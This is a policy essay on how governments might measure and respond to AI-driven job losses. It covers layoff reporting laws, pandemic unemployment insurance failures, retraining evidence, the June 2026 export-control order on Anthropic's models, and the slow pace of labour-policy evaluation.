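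Employers could report the effects, but they say different things to different audiences. New York requires firms to report mass layoffs and since 2025 has asked them whether AI contributed. In the first year, no firm said that it had. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) contrasts this with a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts nationwide from January to November 2026, or 21% of those announced. Employers may impress investors by blaming AI, but admitting it to a regulator brings them only trouble. Even the 142,393 cuts over eleven months are few compared with the roughly 1.7 million layoffs in a typical American month.

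More states are adding reporting requirements. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026, and California's, which includes a quarterly public summary, takes effect in July 2027. New York's legislature has also passed a bill requiring private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

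The main federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which the Democratic senator Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining linked to AI, and the Labor Department to publish the results, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Asking about unfilled posts is an improvement on layoff notices because it could reveal, for example, that an insurer has stopped replacing clerks who leave. But the bill would still rely on firms to judge whether AI caused a change, and a manager who cuts 50 jobs after a bad year and a software upgrade may not know which was responsible.

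AI developers have the most detailed information, because they can see what people ask their models to do. These records show how people use AI but not whether it displaces workers, and they can mislead. An estimate from conversations with Claude implied that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks involved, whereas the workplace evidence that Korinek and colleagues rely on suggests gains of roughly 35% to 57%. Developers also can't see how people use rivals' models, or open-weight models that firms run on their own computers. A statistical agency that could combine several developers' records with payroll data would learn far more than any one company could.

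No data can directly show the jobs that firms would have created without AI, and estimating them from comparisons between firms usually takes years.

### The timing problem

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that AI's effects will come in two phases. AI will first take over narrow kinds of work, and people will move to other tasks and occupations, as they did after earlier inventions. Later, AI agents may become so general and independent that few occupations are left to move to. Leicht guesses that the two phases are perhaps five years apart. Throughout the first phase, people who warned of mass displacement will seem to have been wrong, and they may lose their influence shortly before governments need their proposals.

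Calm early data should therefore change a government's expectations only slightly. Suppose officials put the chance of a second phase at 30%. They think several quiet years are 95% likely if no second phase is coming and 80% likely if one is. After those quiet years, their estimate should fall only to about 27%. The same reasoning also lets forecasters of mass displacement explain away every year in which it doesn't happen. As a remedy, Leicht proposes agreeing in advance which data would show that the second phase had begun, and requiring developers to reveal more about how customers use their models.

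The case for waiting is that early action relies on guesses, and if AI's effects turn out to be modest, officials will have delayed useful technology for nothing. The case for acting early is that preparation takes years. On the faster of Levy Yeyati's two paths, job losses peak about two years after adoption passes 10%, leaving little time to pass a law and train teachers. Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax the industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net, also make this argument. Jason Goldman, a former White House official quoted by Sen. Mark Kelly's office (2026), recalls that policy on internet platforms came years after the consequences.

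Waiting makes most sense for measures that slow automation, because they cost the most if the forecast is wrong. Governments have the most reason to prepare early on benefits, training places and data, which take a long time to build and cost little if the forecast is wrong.

### What a government can undo

Some steps are useful on any of the three courses. Better labour statistics would help in an ordinary recession, and so would a benefit system that can pay claims quickly. Making it easier to enter licensed occupations would help people find work even if AI stalled. An automatic extension of unemployment benefits costs almost nothing until it is triggered. It helps people whatever caused their layoffs, so Congress could pass one without settling any argument about AI.

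Other steps are worth trying because a government can reverse them. Examples are an automation tax that expires after three years unless legislators renew it, a cap on driverless vehicles that rises as safety data come in, or a required notice period before large layoffs. People who benefit from a rule will defend it, but if it has an expiry date, they need a majority to keep it. Even when a rule lapses on time, people cannot recover the benefits they missed while it was in force.

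A few choices are very hard to reverse. If a government promises a basic income for life, some people will leave their careers because of it, and cutting the payment ten years later would strand them. Abolishing payroll taxes would also be hard to undo once employers and workers had adjusted to it.

Waiting can also do lasting harm. A 58-year-old who gives up looking for work seldom returns to it, and a profession that trains no beginners for ten years can't quickly produce experienced staff. A government that wants proof before acting should weigh these losses against the harm of acting too soon.

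## Can public institutions adapt as fast as AI does?

Acting early helps only if an agency can carry out the decision in time. AI developers release new models every few months. Claude Fable 5 was on the market in June 2026, and by November Anthropic had released two newer versions. Public institutions usually take years to act, although a government can act within hours when it gives an order to a single company.

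| Task | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order to one company | Hours | Export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Emergency law | About two weeks | US pandemic relief law, March 2020 |
| Registered nurse's training | Two to four years | US nursing degrees |
| Major federal rule | About four years on average | 16 rules reviewed in 2009 |
| New benefits computer system | Two to seven years | Six US states |
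| Overhaul of US unemployment insurance | 46 years so far | Proposals of a bipartisan commission, 1980 |

The figure for rules comes from *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies normally have to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, which takes time but also exposes mistakes. The figures for computer systems come from Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023), which reports that six states expected to spend between $35 million and $85 million each to replace software up to 50 years old.

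The speed of public agencies is better compared with how fast firms adopt AI than with how fast new models appear, because firms take years to build a model into their work. On the faster of Levy Yeyati's two paths, a state that began replacing its benefits system when adoption reached 10% would finish before job losses peaked only if everything went well.

### Unemployment insurance in the pandemic

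In March 2020, new claims for unemployment benefits in the United States jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record. The states run the system under federal rules, each with its own computers. Congress quickly added three programmes, which covered people the ordinary scheme excluded, made benefits last longer and paid every claimant an extra $600 a week. Congress chose a flat sum partly because many state computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's old wage.

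The programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people and were responsible for much of the quick recovery, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. But nearly every state's computer system crashed in April 2020, and many people waited months for money. In January 2020, about 7% of new recipients had waited more than three weeks for their first payment. That summer the share rose to about half, and it was still 38% in June 2021, NBC Chicago reports.

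Criminals had found the new pandemic unemployment programmes by May 2020. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud cost $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department considers this estimate too high. According to ABC 17 News' *Watchdog agency increases its pandemic unemployment benefits fraud estimate*, the department's inspector general told Congress that at least $191 billion in payments could have been improper, a broader category that includes honest mistakes.

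The rush also hurt honest claimants. Several states asked people only once whether COVID-19 had cost them their job. In the autumn the Labor Department told states that they needed an answer for every week, so these states went back to people who had claimed months earlier. They had to treat anyone who didn't reply as overpaid, even someone who had never received the question.

The clearest failure was a programme that President Trump announced on August 8, 2020, after Congress had let the $600 payment expire. It was supposed to add $400 a week, with the states paying $100 of it, but they had no money for their share. States also needed weeks to reprogram their computers, and fewer than half had begun paying by September 5, when the funding ran out.

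### Repairs since then

In 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to reduce fraud in unemployment insurance, speed up payments and make access fairer. Part of it paid for "tiger teams" of technical and benefits experts who advised states on fixing their systems (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2024). Congress halved the funding in 2023, and the Trump administration took back some of the money states had already received. In May 2025 the department cancelled $29 million of Wisconsin's grants without warning, according to the state's workforce agency (Wisconsin DWD, 2026).

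GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the Labor Department has published a plan to transform the system but has not completed all of it. The department has also set standards for state computer systems but has not yet shown that it has measured the systems against them. Federal agencies have been slow to replace their own computer systems too. In 2019 GAO named the ten federal systems most in need of replacement, and by February 2025 agencies had replaced three, according to GAO's *Information Technology*.

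Some states still pay unemployment benefits late, even without a surge in claims. The US Department of Labor expects states to make 87% of first payments within two or three weeks, depending on the state's rules. New York made 64% on time in the first half of 2025 (Rock, *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’*, 2025). North Carolina made 28% late between July 2024 and November 2025 (North Carolina Office of the State Auditor, *Division of Employment Security First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up*, 2026).

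The department also exceeds its 10% limit for improper payments. The rate in fiscal 2025 was 14.9%, or $5.6 billion (Miller, 2026, *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*). If the error rate stayed the same and benefits grew in proportion to unemployment, a rise in unemployment from 4.2% to 10% would push improper payments to about $13 billion a year. The error rate would probably also rise, because new staff would be handling more claims under new rules.

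### How Germany and Canada scaled up

Germany already had a scheme it could expand. Under *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, an employer cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces at least 60% of the take-home pay that workers lose. In March 2020 parliament let the government loosen the conditions by decree, and by April nearly six million people were on the scheme. German unemployment rose from about 5% to 6.4% that summer, while the American rate peaked at 14.8%. These figures overstate Germany's advantage, because US statistics count people on temporary layoff as unemployed.

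German employers calculated each worker's payment, paid it with the wages and claimed the money back, so officials dealt with roughly 600,000 firms instead of six million people. Checking those firms' claims afterwards took years.

Canada paid people quickly during the pandemic by giving them a flat amount instead of calculating each person's benefit. From April 2020, people who declared that they had lost work because of the pandemic received C$500 a week, often within days of applying. Nearly nine million people claimed it. Canada's auditor general reported in 2022 that pandemic programmes had paid C$4.6 billion to people who did not qualify, and that another C$27.4 billion needed investigation. Despite the errors, people had money when the rent was due. A flat payment suits an emergency better than a decade of automation, because it can exceed a part-time worker's old wage while replacing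 little of an engineer's.

### Which workers are least able to move

Agencies can deliver help more easily if they know who is likely to need it. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Brookings, 2026), Manning, Aguirre and colleagues scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. They then compared the scores with an existing measure of how much of each job a language model could help with. Each score combines workers' savings, their age, the density of their local job market and how well their skills transfer to growing occupations.

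Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million have above-median capacity to adapt. They include software developers, lawyers and financial managers, who tend to have savings and varied skills and to live near other employers. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and 86% of them are women. Most do clerical work, and the largest groups include office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (965,000). These workers make up a larger share of the workforce in state capitals and college towns, such as Springfield, Illinois, and Laramie, Wyoming.

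These scores are averages, and workers within an occupation differ widely. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco will probably find work more easily than a 56-year-old in the same job who has spent a whole career at one small firm. After the 2008 financial crisis, people aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. An agency that used the scores to decide who qualified for help would therefore miss some people who needed it.

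The scores are also relative, so the 26.5 million are better placed than most workers but not necessarily safe. Manning and colleagues drew mainly on evidence from local layoffs, where similar jobs still existed elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for developers, lawyers and financial analysts together, their transferable skills would help them much less. The method is therefore more reliable for gradual change than for the rapid change that worries governments most.

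### What helps people who lose their jobs

The largest test of federal training in recent decades was a randomised evaluation of programmes under the Workforce Investment Act, which Congress replaced in 2014. About 36,000 jobseekers in 28 areas took part. One group could get only basic help, such as job listings, a second could also get one-to-one counselling, and a third could get all of this and funded training. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that counselling raised employment and earnings, but training had no positive effect within 30 months. Jacobs calls the evidence inconclusive. People earn less while they study, so 30 months may be too short, and some people not offered funded training took courses anyway.

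Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost jobs to imports, is a closer parallel to automation. According to Jacobs, a national study found that participants were less likely to be working than similar displaced workers for the first couple of years, and earned slightly less after four years. More recent research is more favourable. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers whose applications went to lenient investigators with those assigned to strict ones, and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The economist Harry Holzer, in *The AI-Jobs Paradox*, thinks the programme improved as it gave people more guidance and trained them for well-paid jobs that employers needed to fill.

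Congress has not renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance since 2022, so the programme accepts no new applications. Holzer proposes a similar programme for workers who lose jobs to automation, which could be funded partly by a modest fee on employers for each worker they displace. State unemployment taxes set a precedent, since employers that lay off more people already pay higher rates.

Training works best when employers help design it. WorkAdvance, a trial that began in 2011, offered places at random to about 2,500 low-income adults in New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio. Four providers screened applicants, trained them for local jobs in fields such as information technology, health care and manufacturing, and supported them after they started work. In the second year, people offered a place earned about $1,900 (14%) more than the others. The largest gains came from the provider that trained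 people for IT support.

That result is less encouraging now because AI can increasingly do IT support. The trial also screened out people who seemed unlikely to succeed, and few participants were experienced office workers who had lost a career. Jacobs adds that such programmes may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. Colleges can at least update short non-credit courses quickly when employers' needs change, and a 2025 law lets low-income students use federal Pell grants for some of these courses.

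Wage insurance reduces the income a displaced worker loses by accepting a lower-paid job. Anthropic cites encouraging evidence from the United States and weaker results from Canada and Germany.

| Country | Who could claim | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Workers aged 50 or over who lost jobs to imports | Half the fall in pay, up to $10,000 over two years | More people in work; extra tax and lower benefits covered the cost |
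| Canada | Displaced workers, chosen at random, who found full-time work within 26 weeks | 75% of the fall in pay, up to C$250 a week for two years | Small, short-lived rise in full-time work |
| Germany | Unemployed people aged 50 or over | Half the fall in take-home pay | Very few claims and no clear effect on employment |

Someone who moved from a $45,000 job to a $35,000 one would have received $5,000 a year under the American scheme. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that those eligible returned to work sooner. The German scheme attracted too few claimants for its evaluation to show much about whether the payment could work, but its low take-up suggests that such schemes need good publicity and simple paperwork. In all three countries, most displaced workers could expect to find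 another job, which may not be true if automation spreads widely.

Short-time work can save jobs that would otherwise disappear in a brief downturn. Giupponi and Landais (2023), in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, studied an Italian scheme that covered firms above a certain size. At firms that used it, hours per worker fell by about 40%, and headcount was about 45% higher than it would have been without the scheme. But weak firms were the most likely to take part, and when a downturn lasted, the scheme kept workers from moving to better ones. Automation rarely reverses, so subsidizing shorter hours for claims clerks would mainly give them more time before their jobs ended. That could still be useful if they spent their free days training or looking for work.

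Denmark protects workers' incomes instead of their jobs, an approach known as flexicurity. Employers can dismiss people fairly easily. Members of an unemployment insurance fund can then receive up to 90% of their old pay for two years, although a cap leaves most full-time workers with much less. In return, they have to look for work and take part in training or job placements.

*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) compares seven European countries and offers encouraging evidence for the Danish system. Displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least income, while those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, largely because fewer of them found another job. No experiment has tested the whole system, and the countries differ in many other ways, so flexicurity may explain only part of the gap. It is also expensive and took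 Denmark decades to build.

Counselling is probably the easiest of these measures to expand quickly. It performed better than training in the American trial, and a state can train counsellors faster than nurses. Evermore wants to rebuild the US Employment Service, a public job-finding network that has lost much of its funding. But counselling doesn't create vacancies, so it would do little to shorten a queue like the one in Levy Yeyati's model if there were too few jobs.

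### Making institutions quicker

Automatic rules are the simplest way to save time. Since 1970 a federal programme has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly added emergency extensions. In December 2020 President Trump signed an extension hours before benefits were due to end, and payments still stopped for a while as states reprogrammed their systems. If the law had set out the extension in advance, states could have written and tested the software beforehand. Lawmakers would still have to choose which indicator starts the extension.

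Expiry dates suit a new tax or restriction, but they can cut off help while people still need it. The $600 weekly supplement to US unemployment benefits expired in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%. A benefit could instead shrink as unemployment falls, with a fixed date only for reviewing how well it works.

A legislature can also let an agency adjust details within set limits. In 2020, Germany's parliament allowed the government to loosen the conditions for short-time work without passing another law. Congress would need to define an agency's powers precisely, because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024. Precise limits also protect the public, because an agency that could only raise an automation tax from 2% to 5% would have much less scope for mistakes or favouritism than one that could set any rate.

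Test permits let officials collect evidence before they write a permanent rule. Examples include Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals and California's staged permits for driverless trucks. Such permits suit products that a regulator can limit to a few users or roads. They are less useful for measuring job losses, because a firm that wants permanent approval may avoid layoffs during the trial.

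Anthropic also proposes a small government unit that would track AI in each industry, test how well public institutions could cope with a shock and warn when the government needed to respond. The proposal is based on the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created in 1946 to advise the president during the move to a peacetime economy. The unit would shorten the time between the first signs of trouble and a decision, but it could not speed up the computer systems that states use to pay benefits. It would depend on AI developers for much of its data, so it would need the legal right to demand records and enough staff to check them.

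### The export controls of June 2026

The US government can act quickly on AI when it has few rules to follow. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

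Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

The department avoided the usual public consultation by using an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it immediately needs a licence. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives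 had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a cyber weapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government did not publish its letter or its evidence.

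On June 26 the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. The episode lasted 18 days. If Sacks was right, a rule that took four years to write would have been useless, but if Anthropic was right, officials cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users because of a minor flaw.

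The order shows that a government can interrupt some virtual automation almost immediately, although the order itself had nothing to do with jobs. An insurer whose claims software ran on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model that evening or bring clerks back to do the work. A competitor running an open-weight model on its own computers could have carried on as usual. Using such orders to protect jobs would therefore severely disrupt some employers and leave others unaffected.

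### What speed costs

When officials act fast, they make more errors because they have less time to check facts, whether they are paying benefits or restricting a model. Fast action also gives more influence to whoever already has their attention. Officials heard about Fable's weakness from Amazon, which has a large financial interest in Anthropic, and competitors, customers and independent experts had no chance to comment before the order took effect. The warning may still have been right, and Amazon's investment gave it a reason to keep quiet.

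Accountability remained weak after the order ended. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government and released the model widely after officials had approved it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress warns that officials could use such approvals to favour political allies or companies in which they have invested. The organisation, a left-leaning critic of the administration, presents this as a risk and does not claim it has happened. Its point about secrecy is better supported, because the administration reportedly finished its rules for the voluntary scheme in early August but had not published them by mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted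 in *The Many Open Questions*. Developers outside the scheme therefore couldn't know which models it covered.

Courts offer limited protection against an order this short. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, but the department lifted the controls within three weeks. Congress moves even more slowly. On June 4, two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law that would require large AI developers to report on their models and submit to independent checks, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*.

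The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The deadlines in such a law would matter a great deal, because officials with 30 days to publish their reasons would never have had to explain an order that lasted 18 days. If they had one week instead, and a judge reviewed any evidence that had to stay secret, they could still act the same evening but would have to justify the order while it was in force.

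## What should policy research have ready before the decisions come?

Officials who have to decide within days can use only research that already exists. This is a particular problem in labour policy, because a good trial of a training or income programme takes years. By the time a training trial has results, AI may be doing the work that the programme taught.

### An evaluation that took eight years

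In June 2016 the US Labor Department funded 53 local programmes to train people for fields such as information technology, health care and advanced manufacturing. Some belonged to a scheme called TechHire and the rest to one for low-income parents. That September the department hired two research firms, Westat and MDRC, to find out whether the programmes worked. The firms ran a randomised trial at five of the programmes, as Gasper, Baier and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (2023). The trial gave 518 people access to the funded training and support, while 434 had to rely on whatever else was available locally.

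| Date | Stage of the evaluation | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Department hires the evaluators | AlphaGo had just beaten a Go champion; no GPT model existed |
| April 2018 to January 2020 | 952 people enrol | GPT-1, then GPT-2 |
| 2021 | First results, after about six months | GPT-3 |
| August 2023 | Two-year results | GPT-4 |
| January 2025 | Three-year results | GPT-4o and o1 |

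*Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper, 2024) found no effect of the programmes on employment or earnings. People with access to them were twice as likely as those without to have completed training after about 18 months (43% against 21%), most often in IT. Even if the IT courses had led to jobs, a government in 2025 could not have known from these results whether they would do the same for people enrolling that year.

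The whole evaluation took 100 months: 19 for preparation, 21 for enrolment, 36 to follow the last person to enrol, and 24 for the final report. Part of the early delay was administrative, because federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they survey the public. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OMB Supporting Statement PRA Part A* (2019), the office approved the first data collection in January 2018, 16 months after the department hired the evaluators.

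If a future evaluator prepared in three months, enrolled everyone in six and reported in another six, the same trial would take 51 months, which is half as long but still more than four years. Publishing early helps only a little. In *Training for High-Tech Jobs*, Tessler, Schaberg and colleagues (2021) found that more people were taking courses, but it was too soon to see an effect on jobs.

The trial was also small. With 952 people, about 60% of them working, it could reliably detect only employment changes of about nine percentage points or more. It would probably have missed a five-point increase, which would be well worth having. With 10,000 people, the threshold would have been below three points.

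### Which findings last

Research on AI itself dates even faster. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication, and 395 days for journal articles. In 35 studies, at least one model family already had a successor, and only three of the 40 clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the figures don't describe the whole field.

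Iacono suggests that claims about what AI can do go out of date quickly, while findings about how people and institutions behave often last longer. Nobody has tested this, but the research on jobs fits it fairly well.

Scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI are outdated. The best known come from a 2023 study, led by researchers at OpenAI, which estimated the tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy papers still rely on them. When other researchers applied the same method with three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Better models could explain part of the difference, but part seems to come from models interpreting the same instructions differently, so recalculating the scores doesn't solve the problem. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about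 jobs that combine thinking with physical work, which would include nursing.

Manning and colleagues estimate that 6.1 million exposed American workers would struggle to adapt. That estimate depends on exposure, which changes with each new AI model, and on workers' savings, ages and local job markets, which change slowly. A statistical agency could update the exposure data every few months and the rest every few years.

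Findings about how people respond to money should stay useful for longer. From November 2020 to October 2023, the non-profit lab OpenResearch (2024) gave 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The group receiving $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less on average. The trial took eight years from planning to results, according to The 19th (2024), but a new AI model doesn't make its finding obsolete. A collapse in hiring might, because the participants lived through a period when jobs were plentiful and knew that the payments would stop after three years.

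| Finding | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|
| Which occupations AI can affect | The next model |
| How much AI speeds up a task | The next model, or a new way of organising the work |
| Which courses lead to jobs | AI learning to do what the course teaches |
| How people use early notice of a layoff | Too few vacancies to apply for |
| Whether help with moving gets people into work | Job losses everywhere at once |
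| How people respond to regular payments | A labour market with little work on offer |

Some evidence becomes harder to collect the longer researchers wait. In an earlier METR study, experienced software developers took 20% longer on tasks with early-2025 AI tools than without them (METR, 2026). METR began a new experiment in August 2025, but so many developers refused to work without AI that it considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate how much AI speeds up work. Trials that need a comparison group without AI should therefore come first.

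### What should be ready on the day

The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says there is no clear plan for responding to a large economic disruption from AI, and it presents a catalogue of policy options. The catalogue is a useful start, but policy research should also have draft bills ready for ministers to use in a crisis.

In April 2008, two US Treasury officials wrote a short memo, known as "Break the Glass", on how the government could rescue the banks. In September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury drew on the memo when it asked Congress for $700 billion. But the Treasury's first draft of the law was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House rejected a longer version before Congress passed one on October 3. The Treasury then gave up its main plan, buying bad mortgage assets, and invested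 in the banks directly, which the memo had listed as an alternative. The preparation saved time, but more work on oversight might have prevented some of the argument.

Lehman's failure also shows the harm a missing procedure can do. The federal deposit insurer had no power to seize and sell an investment bank, and Lehman's bankruptcy spread panic through the credit markets. When Washington Mutual, an ordinary bank, failed ten days later, the insurer seized it and sold it the same day under long-established rules, and depositors lost nothing.

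A prepared labour bill would need a cost estimate that adjusts to the unemployment rate. One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million Americans. If half of them claimed a new benefit of $400 a week, each extra point would cost about $18 billion a year, and legislators could immediately work out the cost at 6% or 12% unemployment. Economists led by Karen Dynan of Harvard have analysed four AI scenarios using the Congressional Budget Office's projections, according to the Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. Starting from official figures makes it easier for Congress to use the results.

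A labour ministry could run a standing trial that offers counselling, wage insurance or help with moving to a small, randomly chosen share of claimants. When layoffs rose, it could enlarge the trial instead of designing a new one. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments, which started in March 2020, used the health service's existing research network and very simple forms. Within about three months it had enrolled more than 11,000 patients and found that a cheap steroid cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A labour trial would take longer to produce results, because finding a lasting job takes longer than recovering from an infection.

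Trials of cash payments also need legal groundwork. According to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment programmes, legislation protected people in the OpenResearch trial from losing means-tested benefits because of the payments. A general law covering approved trials in advance would remove the need to legislate for each one.

A government needs at least two agreed definitions of a robot: a broad one for statistics, such as the Japanese economy ministry's, and a published list of the equipment that a tax or subsidy covers.

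Tokens are a poor unit even for statistics on AI use. The Windfall Trust points out that coding agents use more tokens per request than chatbots, so a rise in token use doesn't mean more work gets done. Computing time would at least cover firms that run open-weight models themselves, but neither measure shows whether anyone lost work.

Defining an AI-related layoff may be the hardest task. Employers attributed about 40% of May 2026 layoffs to AI, compared with 4.5% in the whole of 2025, according to the Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The real share is unlikely to have risen ninefold so quickly.

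An agency could ask employers for facts, such as staffing and output, instead of their motives for cutting jobs. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks to process 100,000 claims a month, installs new software, and a year later has 60 clerks processing 90,000. At the old pace it would need 90 clerks, so falling business explains 10 of the lost jobs and higher output per clerk explains 30. The agency would count the 30 as related to AI. That would sometimes be wrong, for example if the insurer had also simplified its forms or sent work to a contractor.

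Policy research should include rehearsals of how benefits would be delivered. Britain had no scheme for subsidising idle workers' pay when the pandemic began. It announced one on March 20, 2020, and opened it to claims a month later, largely because employers already sent payroll data to the tax authority every payday. The scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. Good records can therefore partly make up for the lack of a plan, but few American states have comparable records. A state could test its systems by running dummy claims through its computers at ten times the normal volume of claims, and by paying a new flat benefit to a few hundred real claimants.

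### Who is doing the work

The largest new source of money is Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which commits $200 million. It covers AI in the workplace, help for people changing jobs, income support, ways of giving workers a stake in AI's growth, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, enough for about 7 to 40 projects. Anthropic wants large randomised trials or ambitious pilots, and prefers researchers who will publish findings as they go. It also suggests a "fire drill", in which one state would rapidly expand selected jobseeker programmes to see whether they still work at that scale.

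Some of the ideas would use up the money quickly. Anthropic would like to fund longer trials of unconditional income at a level people can live on. Paying 1,000 people $2,000 a month for five years would cost $120 million, before research costs.

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange (OpenAI, 2026) is smaller and has a shorter timetable. It offers outside economists $25,000, a further $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data on how people use OpenAI's products. Projects last from two months to a year. That is long enough to study how firms use AI but too short to show what happens to people who lose their jobs.

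The Windfall Trust has focused on scenario exercises. In July 2026 it held a two-day workshop in Washington with Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations considered a slow and a fast version of 2030, then voted on what to start now. The American group favoured taxing AI wealth, widening unemployment insurance and expanding training, but didn't agree on which tax. Participants in the global discussions saw training as useful mainly in the slow version and preferred public investment and social protection in the fast one.

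Some participants wanted triggers that would start benefits automatically. Others replied that governments have historically built such measures only after a crisis. Many also doubted that the proposals were large enough to handle rapid automation. A vote among invited guests shows what a coalition might accept, but it can't show whether a policy works.

The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five possible futures to test their plans against. A US task force run by SCSP and NVIDIA, with a senator from each party among its leaders, found that the data needed to follow AI's effects on work in real time don't exist at the necessary scale or quality. It planned to publish its recommendations later in 2026.

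Economists have also published lists of open questions. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine broad challenges, including income distribution and the transition to transformative AI. Equitable Growth's *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation* (2024) invited proposals from researchers at US universities, with economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman as advisers. These agendas direct research towards important questions, but answering those questions doesn't produce a bill or a tested payment system.

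### Research that AI companies pay for

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Anthropic announced its fund while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company benefits if the public sees it as responsible, and it would pay some of the taxes the fund might study.

Social media research gives reason to worry that companies can influence which questions researchers ask, even without changing any results. Nearly a third of social media studies had undisclosed ties to industry, and studies with such ties were more likely to concentrate on particular topics (UC Irvine, *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry*, 2026). In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) consider how companies' control of data and money can skew a field.

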